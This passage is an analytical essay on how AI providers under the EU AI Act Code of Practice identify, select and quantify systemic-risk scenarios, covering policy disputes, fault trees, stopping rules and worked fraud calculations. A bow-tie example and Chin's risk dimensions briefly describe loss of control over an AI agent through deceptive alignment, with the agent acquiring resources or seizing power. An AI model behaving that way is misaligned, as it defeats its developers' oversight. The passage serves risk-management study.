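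Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a comment from a company that hosts open AI models, criticised this list for favouring remote and speculative dangers. The company thought the list reflected the priorities of a few large developers, who often studied these dangers through elaborate scenarios with little basis in current conditions. It was more worried about accidents from deploying immature AI too widely, such as faulty AI-written code that causes a global computer outage, or biases that add up when several public services rely on the same model.

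Hugging Face called CBRN risks a remote concern in December 2024, but that part of its objection is weaker now that models are far more capable. Its point about accidents still matters for the scenario count. A global outage from faulty code involves no attack, so it doesn't fit cyber offence, and it can happen without anyone losing control of a model. It would enter the analysis only if the provider identified it as a systemic risk in its own search.

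The third draft, which the European Commission published for the independent drafters in March 2025, removed discrimination from the compulsory list. It moved fundamental rights, democratic processes and several other concerns to a list of risks "for potential consideration". Providers had to select a risk from that list only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The drafters described some of the removed risks as serious, but thought that data protection law, the AI Act's own rules for AI systems and other laws could address them better. According to *EU's general purpose AI code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters also reasoned that a developer can't know all the ways people will use a general-purpose model, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible.

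Several of the politicians who had negotiated the Act objected in a letter to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen that became public on 25 March. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council of member states. They argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models fall under the strict rules with the question of which risks providers must assess. High capabilities help determine which models are covered, but the provider of a covered model must assess all the systemic risks it poses, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. The politicians said that the draft made assessing these risks entirely voluntary. This was somewhat exaggerated, since providers did have to select a foreseeable risk if it passed the capability test, but the test would have excluded many of the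 risks that worried the legislators.

Civil society organisations and individual experts sent Virkkunen a similar letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights. They were also concerned about child sexual abuse material and intimate images created or shared without consent. They argued that the draft replaced an open investigation of risks with the provider's own choice of which risks to consider. They said this would also limit later checks, because outside assessors would look only at the risks the provider had already identified.

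The Center for Democracy and Technology, one of the signatories, examined whether other laws filled the gap. According to its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Digital Services Act requires fundamental rights assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model developers don't run one. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would cover recruitment software, but they require its maker to manage only the risks it can reduce through the software's design or by providing technical information. The maker usually can't retrain the underlying model.

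The drafters' argument still has some force, because the recruitment company knows how employers use its product. It can test the rankings for bias, switch to another model or require a person to review rejections. But the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems that would apply to the company, so for now this alternative protection is weaker than the drafters expected.

While the legislators were alarmed, the member states' representatives on the AI Board welcomed the recent changes in the third draft, according to the Board's minutes (European Commission, 2025).

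The final Code is a compromise. Every provider has to consider five types of risk when it lists its candidate systemic risks. Fundamental rights are one of the five, and the examples now include concentration of power as well as discrimination and democratic processes. The drafters also added a source of risk, namely capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights. But they didn't restore discrimination to the compulsory list, and they kept the capability test. A provider must therefore consider discrimination, but it needs scenarios about it only if it concludes that the risk is systemic.

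Benifei said the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. But he also joined other members of the European Parliament in accusing the Commission of allowing last-minute changes that weakened risk assessment and removed public transparency requirements.

### When is a risk "specific" to advanced capabilities?

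Whether a provider needs a fifth set of scenarios now depends largely on what makes a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares three interpretations of that phrase.

Under the strictest interpretation, a risk qualifies only if older models pose no risk of that kind at all. This would exclude discrimination, but also cyberattacks and biological weapons, since older models can give some help with those too. Under the loosest, the risk only has to arise from something that advanced models can do, even if older models can do it as well. Discrimination and false information would then easily qualify, because writing text would be enough. Hacker and colleagues would prefer an open approach like this, but find it hard to reconcile with the Act, which ties high-impact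 capabilities to benchmark performance and training compute.

They conclude that the law supports an intermediate interpretation. A risk is specific if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher for the most advanced models than for less advanced ones. Under this test, CBRN risks qualify even though older models can also provide some chemistry information, but a large harm doesn't count if older models cause about as much of it.

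This interpretation makes the fundamental rights question partly empirical. CDT cites research finding that larger language models were more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even though they understood the dialect better. If a provider's newest model showed the same pattern, it would be hard to argue that the risk was unrelated to advanced capabilities.

Even where newer models are less biased, a provider could find that the risk has fallen or risen, depending on whether it compares error rates or total harm. Suppose employers used an older model to screen 2 million applications a year and it wrongly rejected 4% of them because of bias. A new model halves that rate to 2%, but it is so much better at reading CVs that employers use it for 20 million applications a year. The number of people wrongly rejected rises fivefold, from 80,000 to 400,000.

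Total harm seems the better measure, because the Act's definition refers to effects on society and to a model's reach. In this example, the greater reach also results from the model's capabilities. The case would be weaker if employers had switched to the new model only because it was cheaper. Another of the Joint Research Centre's outside studies, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, treats bias as a risk that becomes systemic when many people use a model. That supports paying attention to reach, but the Act's separate condition about capabilities still applies.

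A provider might also deny that discrimination has a significant impact on the "Union market". Hacker and colleagues reject a purely economic reading of that phrase, because the Act's definition includes effects on fundamental rights as a cause of market impact and because protecting those rights is one of the Act's aims. They concede that the wording isn't conclusive. This dispute matters less for biased hiring, since excluding qualified people from jobs has an economic effect as well as violating their rights.

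Sexualised images are a harder case. Hacker and colleagues describe how xAI's model Grok produced intimate images of people without their consent at scale on the social network X. xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, so it must take relevant information about serious incidents into account when it compiles its candidates, and such images are among the Code's examples. However, less advanced image models can also "undress" people in photos, so on the intermediate interpretation xAI could argue that the risk isn't specific to its most advanced models. Building a model into a huge social network makes the harm much greater, which a critic could cite in response, but that increase comes mainly from the network and not from the model's capabilities.

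X also has to assess risks under the Digital Services Act. Under a recital in the AI Act, this assessment is presumed to fulfil the corresponding AI Act duties for models built into very large platforms, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. xAI may therefore not need to write separate scenarios about such images, even though few would dispute that the harm was real and widespread.

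## How many scenarios are enough

Each systemic risk could unfold in an unlimited number of ways, so a provider has to generate candidate scenarios, select a list short enough to analyse, and decide when to stop. Researchers have developed several good ways to generate candidates, and at least one team has documented how it selected from them, but there is no agreed rule for when to stop.

### Combining attackers, targets and methods

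The simplest way to generate misuse scenarios is to list the kinds of attacker, target and attack, and then combine them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) recommends taking these lists from existing sources, so that others can repeat the exercise. For cyberattacks, the paper uses a five-level scale of attackers from the research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1 (amateur attempts by hobbyists) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). It takes targets from official lists of critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and healthcare, and attack methods from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

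These lists give 560 possible combinations, which is consistent with five attacker levels, the 16 sectors on the American list and seven types of attack (5 × 16 × 7).

A grid like this makes gaps easy to see. A provider that has only written about criminals attacking hospitals will see that it has nothing on states or power stations. But the number of combinations depends on how finely the lists are divided. Splitting every sector into small and large organisations would double the total to 1,120 without adding a new method of attack. The grid also suits some risks better than others. Loss of control may involve no attacker, and Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

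### Working backward from a harm or forward from a trigger

Safety engineers often use fault trees, which start from a harm and work backward to its causes. The analyst first states the harm precisely, for example that criminals lock a hospital's patient records and the hospital can't restore them. The analyst then identifies what this would require, using an AND gate to join conditions that must all hold and an OR gate to join alternatives.

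In this example, the harm occurs only if the criminals get into the network AND the hospital has no usable backup. Suppose they can get in through a software flaw that an AI model finds OR with a password they obtain through AI-written emails. The backup might be unusable because the criminals delete it OR because the hospital never tested it. The tree then has 2 × 2 = 4 "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of causes enough to produce the harm. Each can become a scenario.

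*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) suggests prioritising minimal cut sets when there are too many pathways to quantify, because these are the most direct routes to failure. It also sketches a fault tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. The branches include convincing fake media, human overseers who fail to spot the fakes, and recommendation algorithms that spread them. Fault trees can therefore handle manipulation as well as technical attacks.

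An event tree runs in the other direction, from a trigger to its possible consequences. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases an insufficiently safeguarded model that can create very convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on three yes-or-no questions: whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. It has four endings rather than the possible eight, because a branch ends if nobody adapts the model or if the defences detect the method.

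Analysts can also join the two kinds of tree around a central event, in a diagram called a bow-tie. Touzet and colleagues put the loss of control over a powerful AI agent in the middle, with three causes on the left and three consequences on the right. The causes include deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the consequences include the agent acquiring new resources. Linking each cause to each consequence would give nine candidate scenarios.

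All these trees depend on where the analyst starts. A fault tree for locked hospital records will never lead to an attack on the electricity grid, however carefully it is drawn. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes a further problem that is specific to AI. Nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts and combine their failure rates, as engineers do with the generators, transformers and cables of a power network. The model may also fail in ways that are not in anyone's diagram.

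### Starting from the AI system

Wisakanto and colleagues therefore start from the properties of the AI system and not from a particular harm or attacker. They sort these properties, which they call aspects, into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning or pattern recognition;
- domain knowledge, such as knowledge of software flaws or human psychology;
- affordances, meaning the inputs, configurations and surroundings through which the system can act, such as access to a particular programming interface;
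- impact domains, meaning the individuals, parts of society or parts of the natural world that could suffer harm.

Their taxonomy divides these categories into groups, then single aspects, clusters of hazards and finally individual hazards. The lowest level contains only examples, so assessors have to add hazards that fit their own system. They can draw on incident collections, experts or specialist catalogues. For instance, they could take phishing from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics, and adapt it into a hazard where an AI system tailors deceptive messages to each victim.

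The assessors then carry out a "bottleneck analysis", in which they imagine one aspect at the highest level plausible for the system while holding all the others fixed. They ask which new harms would become possible, and at what level. They also look for harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something people don't want, and from incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. Finally, they examine how different aspects might interact.

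Suppose a model can currently work on a task for a day before it loses track. Assessors focusing on its ability to plan might imagine that it could keep going for a month. In one scenario, it carries out a long break-in to a company's network with almost no human help. In another, it misunderstands an instruction while maintaining a hospital's computers, and competently carries out a long plan based on that mistake. An analyst who combined attackers, targets and methods could easily miss the second scenario because it has no attacker.

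This method is better suited to finding harms without a precedent, but it produces a lot of material. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and describe their method as sampling the possibilities. They choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming. The categories also overlap on purpose, so one scenario can appear in several places, and a long list doesn't prove good coverage.

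*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers a simpler approach. The analyst names a hazard, an event that releases it and the consequence, then draws the steps between them. In Chin's biological example, the hazard is an AI tool for designing biological agents. A malicious person uses it to design, produce and release one, which causes mass injury and death. Chin gives one example scenario for each of six catastrophic risks, and acknowledges that these don't cover a significant share of the ways the risks could come about.

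Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, which could help a provider check whether its scenarios are varied. The dimensions include whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from one AI agent or several, and whether it follows a direct path or involves feedback and chain reactions. In Chin's account, sudden loss of control follows a direct path from one very capable AI system, whereas gradual loss of control involves many systems that slowly weaken society's ability to cope. A provider that wrote ten scenarios about a single AI system seizing power would therefore learn little about gradual loss of control.

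None of these methods can guarantee that a list is complete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier warning that taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness. Incident databases don't solve this problem, since many rely on voluntary reports, and people may report the events that attract the most attention rather than the most likely or severe ones. The paper also lists how to identify unprecedented events systematically as an open problem.

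### From hundreds of combinations to nine scenarios

The best-documented example of selecting scenarios comes from a companion study on cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine risk models, each based on a different scenario. The researchers first considered five dimensions: the attacker, the target, the method, the attacker's intent and the strength of the target's defences. They kept the first three, because the target largely determines the defences, and the attacker and method largely determine the intent.

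They then simplified the lists. They sorted the infrastructure sectors into four groups with similar weaknesses and similar attractions for attackers. They also replaced some of the attack types, because a term such as "phishing" describes only one step of an attack. After combining attackers with targets, and those pairs with methods, they applied four principles:

- They favoured attacks that have been common in the past, such as ransomware against companies.
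- They removed unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.
- They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers noticeable help.
- They removed scenarios that were very similar to others.

Four cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds helped to refine the list over several rounds. The result was:

| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Method |
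|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Deceptive messages, including fake business emails |
| Data breach | OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Bought passwords, then data theft and extortion |
| Sale of network access | OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and password-stealing software |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Flooding a service with traffic |
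| Ransomware, small company | OC3 | Small companies with money or valuable data | Flaw in a public-facing application, then extortion |
| Ransomware, large company | OC3 | Large companies with money or valuable data | Flaw in a public-facing application, then extortion |
| Sabotage, small facility | OC4 | Critical infrastructure | Moving from office computers to industrial controls |
| Sabotage, large facility | OC4 | Critical infrastructure | Moving from office computers to industrial controls |
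| Espionage | OC5 | Targets of interest to states | Malware that changes form, then data theft |

The table covers all five levels of attacker but covers targets unevenly. Six of the nine scenarios concern organisations with money or valuable data, and none concerns the fourth group of targets, transport and emergency services. The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs because the researchers wanted to know whether AI helps attackers move on to larger and better-defended victims. This is a good reason to include the pairs, but it means the nine scenarios cover only seven kinds of attack.

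The principles are sensible for a research project that can only build a few models, but two of them, past frequency and realism, are risky for a provider because they favour attacks that people can already carry out without AI. Hobbyists generally can't attack critical infrastructure today, so the study leaves that combination out, yet a capable enough model might make it possible. The methodology paper partly allows for this, since it also recommends looking for scenarios that AI newly makes possible. The cyber study explains why that is difficult. If unskilled hackers never attack uranium-processing equipment today, researchers have no past rate to scale up. Murray and colleagues think entirely novel threats would need a different approach.

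The principle about expected AI help depends on a guess, which the modelling is supposed to test. The researchers expected noticeable help in all nine scenarios, but with the AI systems of the time, the study's models showed higher total risk in only seven. Some of the decreases may come from the way AI models simulated the expert estimates for most scenarios. Still, a provider's expectations can be wrong in either direction, and if it wrongly expects AI not to help an attacker, it will never build the model that would correct the mistake.

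The study also measures only economic damage, although cyberattacks can injure or kill people. Even the selected scenarios can be incomplete. For example, criminals could use stolen passwords in several ways in the scenario about selling network access, but the researchers modelled only ransomware attacks. They often narrowed a scenario to make its estimate more accurate, and they acknowledge that covering much more of the total cyber risk at the same accuracy would take many more models.

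### What a partial set leaves out

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts from AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance discussed this problem. The paper concludes that there are no objective criteria for a "sufficient" set of scenarios. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has established taxonomies, and loss of control, which has no historical equivalents, is harder still to map.

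Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may produce lower bounds, where the real risk is at least as large as the estimate, because missing scenarios tend to make the total too low. A lower bound can still help a company find the most important pathways or compare safeguards. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a risk is below an acceptable limit, because that decision requires an upper bound or a worst case.

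The share of total harm that the modelled scenarios cover can determine whether a provider releases a model. In an invented example, a provider distinguishes four kinds of attacker, five kinds of target and three methods, which gives 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations. It models nine of them and finds that its AI model would add €30 million of expected harm a year through those nine. If they account for 70% of the harm across all 60, the total is €30 million ÷ 0.7, or about €43 million. If they account for only 40%, it is €30 million ÷ 0.4, or €75 million. If the provider had decided to accept no more than €50 million, it would release the model in the first case but not in the second.

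The provider can't work out the right percentage from its nine models, because they contain no information about the other 51 combinations. It also can't use 15% (nine out of 60), because the nine might include all the most damaging attacks or hardly any of them.

The €30 million is a lower bound only if the estimates for the nine scenarios are sound. Suppose experts overestimated the attackers' chances and the true figure for the nine is €15 million. Even if those nine account for only 70% of the harm, the total is then about €21 million, which is less than the supposed minimum. Counting the same attack in two scenarios would also inflate the estimate. A provider therefore can't assume that its total is too low just because it left scenarios out.

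It could get some idea of the missing harm by making rough estimates for ten of the 51 remaining combinations, chosen at random, which would take far less work than modelling all 51 in full. If the ten averaged €0.4 million a year, all 51 would come to about €20 million, and the total to about €50 million. But a few attacks often cause most of the harm. If one of the 51 combinations accounted for €40 million on its own, a random sample of ten would miss it about 80% of the time. The sample would also miss any attack that doesn't fit one of the 60 combinations.

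The Murray team's methodology paper requires the chosen models to represent "a sufficiently large part of the risk space", but it gives no percentage. When it compares its method with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, it describes the method as designed to map all possible scenarios. That aim is hard to reconcile with its later statement that modelling them all is neither possible nor necessary. Jackson and colleagues list methods for assessing coverage among their research priorities, including ways to tell whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound.

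### Where nuclear and chemical safety analysts stop

Nuclear engineers have a numerical answer to part of this problem. The fault and event trees for a reactor can produce an enormous number of accident sequences, most of them extremely unlikely. Analysts set a cutoff frequency and have their software ignore anything below it, a step called truncation. They then lower the cutoff to see whether the total accident frequency changes. In an example given in the American standard for nuclear risk assessments, from the engineering society ASME and the American Nuclear Society, analysts can stop when each tenfold reduction in the cutoff changes the total by less than the one before, and the last changes it by less than 5%.

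For example, analysts might first estimate a core-damage frequency of 2.00 per 100,000 reactor-years. Lowering the cutoff tenfold raises the estimate to 2.16, an increase of 8%. Another tenfold reduction raises it to 2.20, an increase of just under 2%, so the analysts can stop lowering the cutoff.

Before building the trees, they can also screen out whole types of initiating event. One criterion in the same standard allows this for events that happen less than once in ten million reactor-years, unless the events could bypass the containment or break open the reactor vessel. These exceptions matter because a very rare event can still contribute a lot of risk if its consequences are severe.

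An AI provider could borrow the convergence test. Suppose its first nine scenarios add up to €30 million of expected yearly harm. Modelling nine more adds €6 million, or 20%, and the next nine add €1 million, or just under 3%. The provider might reasonably stop at 27. It would have to choose the batches carefully, though, because a batch of trivial scenarios would make the total appear to settle before it has.

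The test would only show that the total had settled within the provider's own list. If the list omitted an attack method, running more batches wouldn't reveal it. Nuclear analysts can overlook things too, but they have a plan of the plant and decades of operating records. Jackson and colleagues consider the crucial difference to be that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor fails but can't yet do so for general-purpose AI in open-ended environments.

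Screening by frequency transfers less well, because the frequency of an attack may depend on the model the provider is assessing. Amateurs might almost never attack an electricity grid before a model's release and do so every year afterwards. A provider could still screen out such a scenario if tests showed that its model gave amateurs no useful help, but it would have to make that decision again for each more capable model.

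The EU has its own precedent in chemical safety, the Seveso III Directive of 2012, which applies to sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Operators of the sites with the largest quantities must write a safety report showing that they have identified the possible major-accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures. The report must describe the scenarios in detail, with their probability or the conditions under which they could occur. It must cover operational causes, external causes such as an accident at a neighbouring site, and natural causes such as floods. It must also assess the consequences and review past accidents involving the same substances and processes.

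The Directive doesn't specify how many scenarios companies must identify. It relies on types of cause that companies must cover, the record of past accidents and an authority that examines the report. The EU has therefore long required companies to identify scenarios without setting a number, and the lack of a number in the Code isn't unusual in itself.

The list of causes would be easy to adapt to AI. A provider could be required to consider deliberate misuse, accidents in ordinary use, theft of the model and harmful actions by the model. This would prevent some obvious omissions, such as a set of biological scenarios that includes no accidents. The rest of the approach is harder to transfer. The operator of a chemical plant knows how many tonnes of chlorine its tank holds and can calculate how far a complete release would spread. An AI model has no comparable limit on the harm it could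 contribute to, and there are few past accidents to review. The Directive also requires operators to review their reports at least every five years, or sooner if new facts justify it, which for AI would probably happen several times a year.

### Possible stopping rules for AI

One option is to have several teams write scenarios independently and stop when they no longer find anything new. They can estimate how many scenarios are missing from the overlap between their lists, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose one team finds 20 scenarios, another finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it probably found about half of all there are, which suggests a total of 50. Together the teams have 35 different scenarios and may be missing about 15.

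This calculation assumes that the teams are independent and that all scenarios are equally easy to find. But the teams may have read the same reports, attended the same universities and asked the same AI models for ideas. If this raised the overlap from 10 to 18, the estimated total would fall to 20 × 25 ÷ 18, or about 28. With 27 different scenarios between them, the teams would appear almost finished, even though much of their overlap came from shared backgrounds and sources. Still, if two competent teams produce very different lists, neither list is likely to be complete. For risk estimates, Jackson and colleagues likewise recommend comparing models built on different assumptions, since disagreement can show which assumptions matter most.

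Another possible rule is to stop adding scenarios when a new one wouldn't require any new safeguard. If a provider's filter already blocks detailed help with growing dangerous viruses, the provider may not need another scenario about a different virus that the same filter would block. This rule excludes near-copies and fits the Code's requirement that scenarios be "necessary".

The harms from scenarios that share a safeguard still add up. Suppose ten kinds of attack would each cause €5 million of expected harm a year, and one filter prevents 90% of it. This leaves €0.5 million for each kind, or €5 million in total. A provider that wrote only one of these scenarios would choose the right filter but report only a tenth of the remaining harm. The rule therefore works better for choosing safeguards than for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It also depends on what people know about the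 safeguards, because two scenarios may seem to need the same filter until somebody finds a way around it that works for only one of them.

A provider could also analyse just the worst credible case. If even that case were acceptable, it might seem unnecessary to model the milder ones. This is attractive because it aims at an upper bound on the risk, which a decision about acceptability needs. It could work well for a model that plainly lacks an ability every serious version of the harm requires.

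For more capable models, though, the worst single event isn't always the largest risk. The €2 billion attack on the electricity grid in the earlier example adds €20 million a year in expected harm. If a model also enables 100,000 frauds a year that cost €1,000 each, those add €100 million. People will also disagree about what is credible, and a provider that judged the most alarming scenarios not credible could end up with a quite mild worst case. The cyber study acknowledges that experts struggle to estimate the likelihood and size of extreme events, and that rare catastrophes may account for much of the expected harm.

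The remaining option is for a provider to give its scenarios to outsiders who had no part in writing them, and to stop adding scenarios only when they can no longer find a missing one that would noticeably change the estimate or the decision. Outsiders are more likely to notice assumptions that everyone inside the company shares. Some workshop participants favoured a similar division of work for risk models, in which providers build at least the basic models and outside evaluators test, challenge or extend them with independent information.

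Their failure to find a gap would mean little if they had only two days to look, or if the company had chosen people unlikely to object. Ziosi and colleagues describe early audits in which the developer selected and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication of negative results. They also note that few organisations have the resources for rigorous outside evaluations. Secrecy is another obstacle, particularly for biological weapons, because a detailed scenario could help an attacker. The workshop participants suggested sharing general findings widely and the details only with trusted technical bodies.

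Outside challenge seems the most promising of these rules for finding scenarios a provider has overlooked, and the convergence test seems the best for deciding how many scenarios on a known list to model. A provider could roughly estimate the harm from all 60 combinations, model those with the largest estimates in batches until the total stops changing much, and then pay outsiders to look for scenarios it missed. If they found a serious one, the provider's method would probably have missed others too. If they found none, the provider would still have to allow for harm from scenarios outside its list, and no current method can estimate how much.

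## How detailed a scenario must be

After choosing its scenarios, a provider has to decide how much to write about each one. The Code doesn't define levels of detail, but five are easy to distinguish. In this table's invented example, a gang uses an AI model to pose as a company's supplier so that the company pays the supplier's invoices into the gang's bank account.

| Level of detail | Example | What a provider can decide |
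|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Criminals use the model for fraud that causes large losses across the EU | Whether the risk deserves analysis |
| Narrative with attacker and target | A gang with two programmers and €50,000 targets medium-sized manufacturers | Which experts to consult and what kind of attacker to imitate in tests |
| Causal chain | An employee believes the gang's emails, then approves a payment, and the bank lets it through | Where a safeguard could stop the fraud |
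| Causal chain tied to evaluations | The provider tests how well the model impersonates a supplier, and asks banks how many false payments they block | Which tests to run and which results would change its conclusion |
| Model with probabilities and severity | Gangs make 1,000 attempts a year, each step has a probability, and each success costs €1 million | Whether the expected loss exceeds a limit and which safeguard reduces it most |

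A scenario that states only an outcome, such as fraud, leaves nearly every detail unspecified. Two people at the same company could picture different frauds and both conclude that the risk was small, without noticing that they had assessed different things.

Evaluators can already tell from a narrative which attackers' skills they have to match. A lone scammer would probably type requests into a chat window. A gang with two programmers might fine-tune the model and connect it to hundreds of email accounts.

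A causal chain is useful even before anyone adds numbers. Murray and colleagues point out that it gives test results, incident reports and experiments a common framework, and that it can reveal abilities that are dangerous only in combination. In the fraud example, a model's ability to write convincing emails may be a minor concern until it can also keep up a month-long correspondence with an accountant.

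Estimating a risk as a number, rather than describing it as "low", makes it possible to compare the risk with a limit. For example, the American aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

Companies don't always go through the levels in order. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a table from Meta's safety framework that covers large-scale fraud. The outcome is widespread economic damage from scams. The scenario is a scam that AI runs from start to finish, including winning victims' trust and moving the money, for much less than the same service costs on the black market. The table then lists the abilities this would take, such as planning and carrying out long tasks with software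 tools. Evaluators can test for these abilities, but the table doesn't specify who the scammers are, how likely each part is to succeed or how much victims would lose.

### What Measures 3.3 and 3.4 require

Risk modelling under Measure 3.3 means specifying the pathways to harm, so a provider needs to finish with a causal chain, even if it started with a half-page narrative. The provider must also take into account the information it has gathered about the risk, including evaluation results. It can hardly do that without knowing which step in the chain each result affects, so the measure seems to call for a causal chain tied to evaluations.

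Measure 3.4 lets the provider choose the format of its estimate, so the provider doesn't have to build a model with numerical probabilities. Samwald and colleagues mention verbal scores such as "moderate", a verbal matrix such as "unlikely" probability and "high" impact, and a matrix with ranges of percentages and euros.

The text expressly accepts verbal estimates, though the same measure requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods of estimation. An AI Office official might reasonably object that the most advanced methods are now numerical, but the requirement more plausibly applies to how the provider reaches its estimates. A provider therefore can't simply have one employee rate a risk "moderate". It could, for example, ask several experts to judge each step independently, and define in advance that "unlikely" means a chance of less than 5% a year.

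It would also be hard to prove that the state of the art is numerical, because Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what counts as state of the art in AI risk modelling. A middle option is to sort likelihood and severity into bands that span orders of magnitude, which is how Murray and colleagues describe the method Wisakanto's team uses. With such bands, a provider can distinguish a 10% chance from a 0.1% chance without claiming to know whether the figure is 10% or 12%.

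Verbal scores still have a practical disadvantage. In its Model Report, a provider has to compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when evaluators draw out its full abilities. If the provider rates both "moderate", the AI Office learns almost nothing about whether the safeguards work. The provider would at least have to explain, step by step, what the safeguards change.

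### The fraud in numbers

Murray and colleagues have published the most fully documented method for the most detailed level. They calculate risk as the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt completes every step in the chain, times the harm from each success. For deliberate misuse, they split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could affect these differently. It might attract new criminals, let existing ones work faster, or both.

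Suppose that without AI, 100 gangs each try the supplier fraud ten times a year, which makes 1,000 attempts. In 50% of them, the employee believes the emails. Of those employees, 40% approve the payment, and banks let 10% of the approved payments through. Each success costs the victim €1 million. The expected loss is:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × €1 million = €20 million a year

This is the baseline. Now suppose that an AI model lets each gang make twenty attempts instead of ten, and that its emails are good enough for 60% of employees to believe them. The rest stays the same:

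2,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1 × €1 million = €48 million a year

The model's uplift is therefore €28 million a year.

The provider could have replaced the whole calculation with a single estimate that successful frauds would rise from 20 to 48 a year. The total would be the same, but the provider couldn't use it to choose a safeguard. Limits on bulk use that brought the gangs back to ten attempts each would cut the loss from €48 million to €24 million. Training the model to refuse to impersonate companies, so that the share of employees who believed the emails fell back to 50%, would cut the loss only to €40 million.

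Merged estimates are also harder to update. Suppose tests suggest that the next version is better at persuading hesitant employees, so that 60% of those who believe the emails approve the payment. The provider can replace 0.4 with 0.6 and get €72 million. If it had only the merged estimate, its experts would have to start again.

Murray and colleagues' nine cyber models suggest that such differences matter. None of the four factors in the models (the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per attack) was consistently the main reason AI changed the risk. A factor that was crucial in one scenario could be insignificant in another, and a provider that estimated only totals would not see this.

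### Where the numbers come from

The researchers first estimate the baseline from historical rates and incident reports, and have an expert check it. To test whether such checks work, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one expert, and an invented figure may be easier to spot than an honest mistake.

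The team estimates the effect of AI using "key risk indicators", which are measurements of an AI system that provide indirect evidence about a step. It mainly uses benchmarks, because they are cheap to run on each new model. A benchmark must be relevant to the step, accepted by other researchers and still too hard for the best models to solve completely.

Experts have to translate benchmark scores into probabilities of a successful attack, because benchmarks don't measure those probabilities. The researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask the experts how likely a particular attack step would be to succeed with help from an AI model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. When a new AI model comes out, its benchmark score shows which of the experts' existing estimates applies.

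The experts follow a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each first makes estimates alone, then discusses them with the others and revises them. For every number, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. This procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence.

The researchers then fit a curve to each expert's answers that shows how likely the expert considers each value. For quantities such as financial damage, the average of the curve is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the curve for the loss per fraud runs from €0.4 million to €2.4 million and peaks at €0.8 million, the average is (0.4 + 3.2 + 2.4) ÷ 6, or €1 million. A provider that used the most likely value instead would underestimate the expected loss by a fifth.

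The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each parameter from its curve and calculates the result. One draw for the fraud might be 1,700 attempts, probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.08, and €1.2 million per success, which gives about €40 million. The next might be 2,400 attempts, probabilities of 0.65, 0.4 and 0.12, and €0.9 million per success, which gives about €67 million. After thousands of draws, the provider can make claims such as "there is a 10% chance that the expected yearly loss is above €100 million".

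This percentage describes the experts' uncertainty about the average year, not how bad an unusually bad year could be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total harm when rare disasters cause much of it, and they recommend modelling such extremes separately.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

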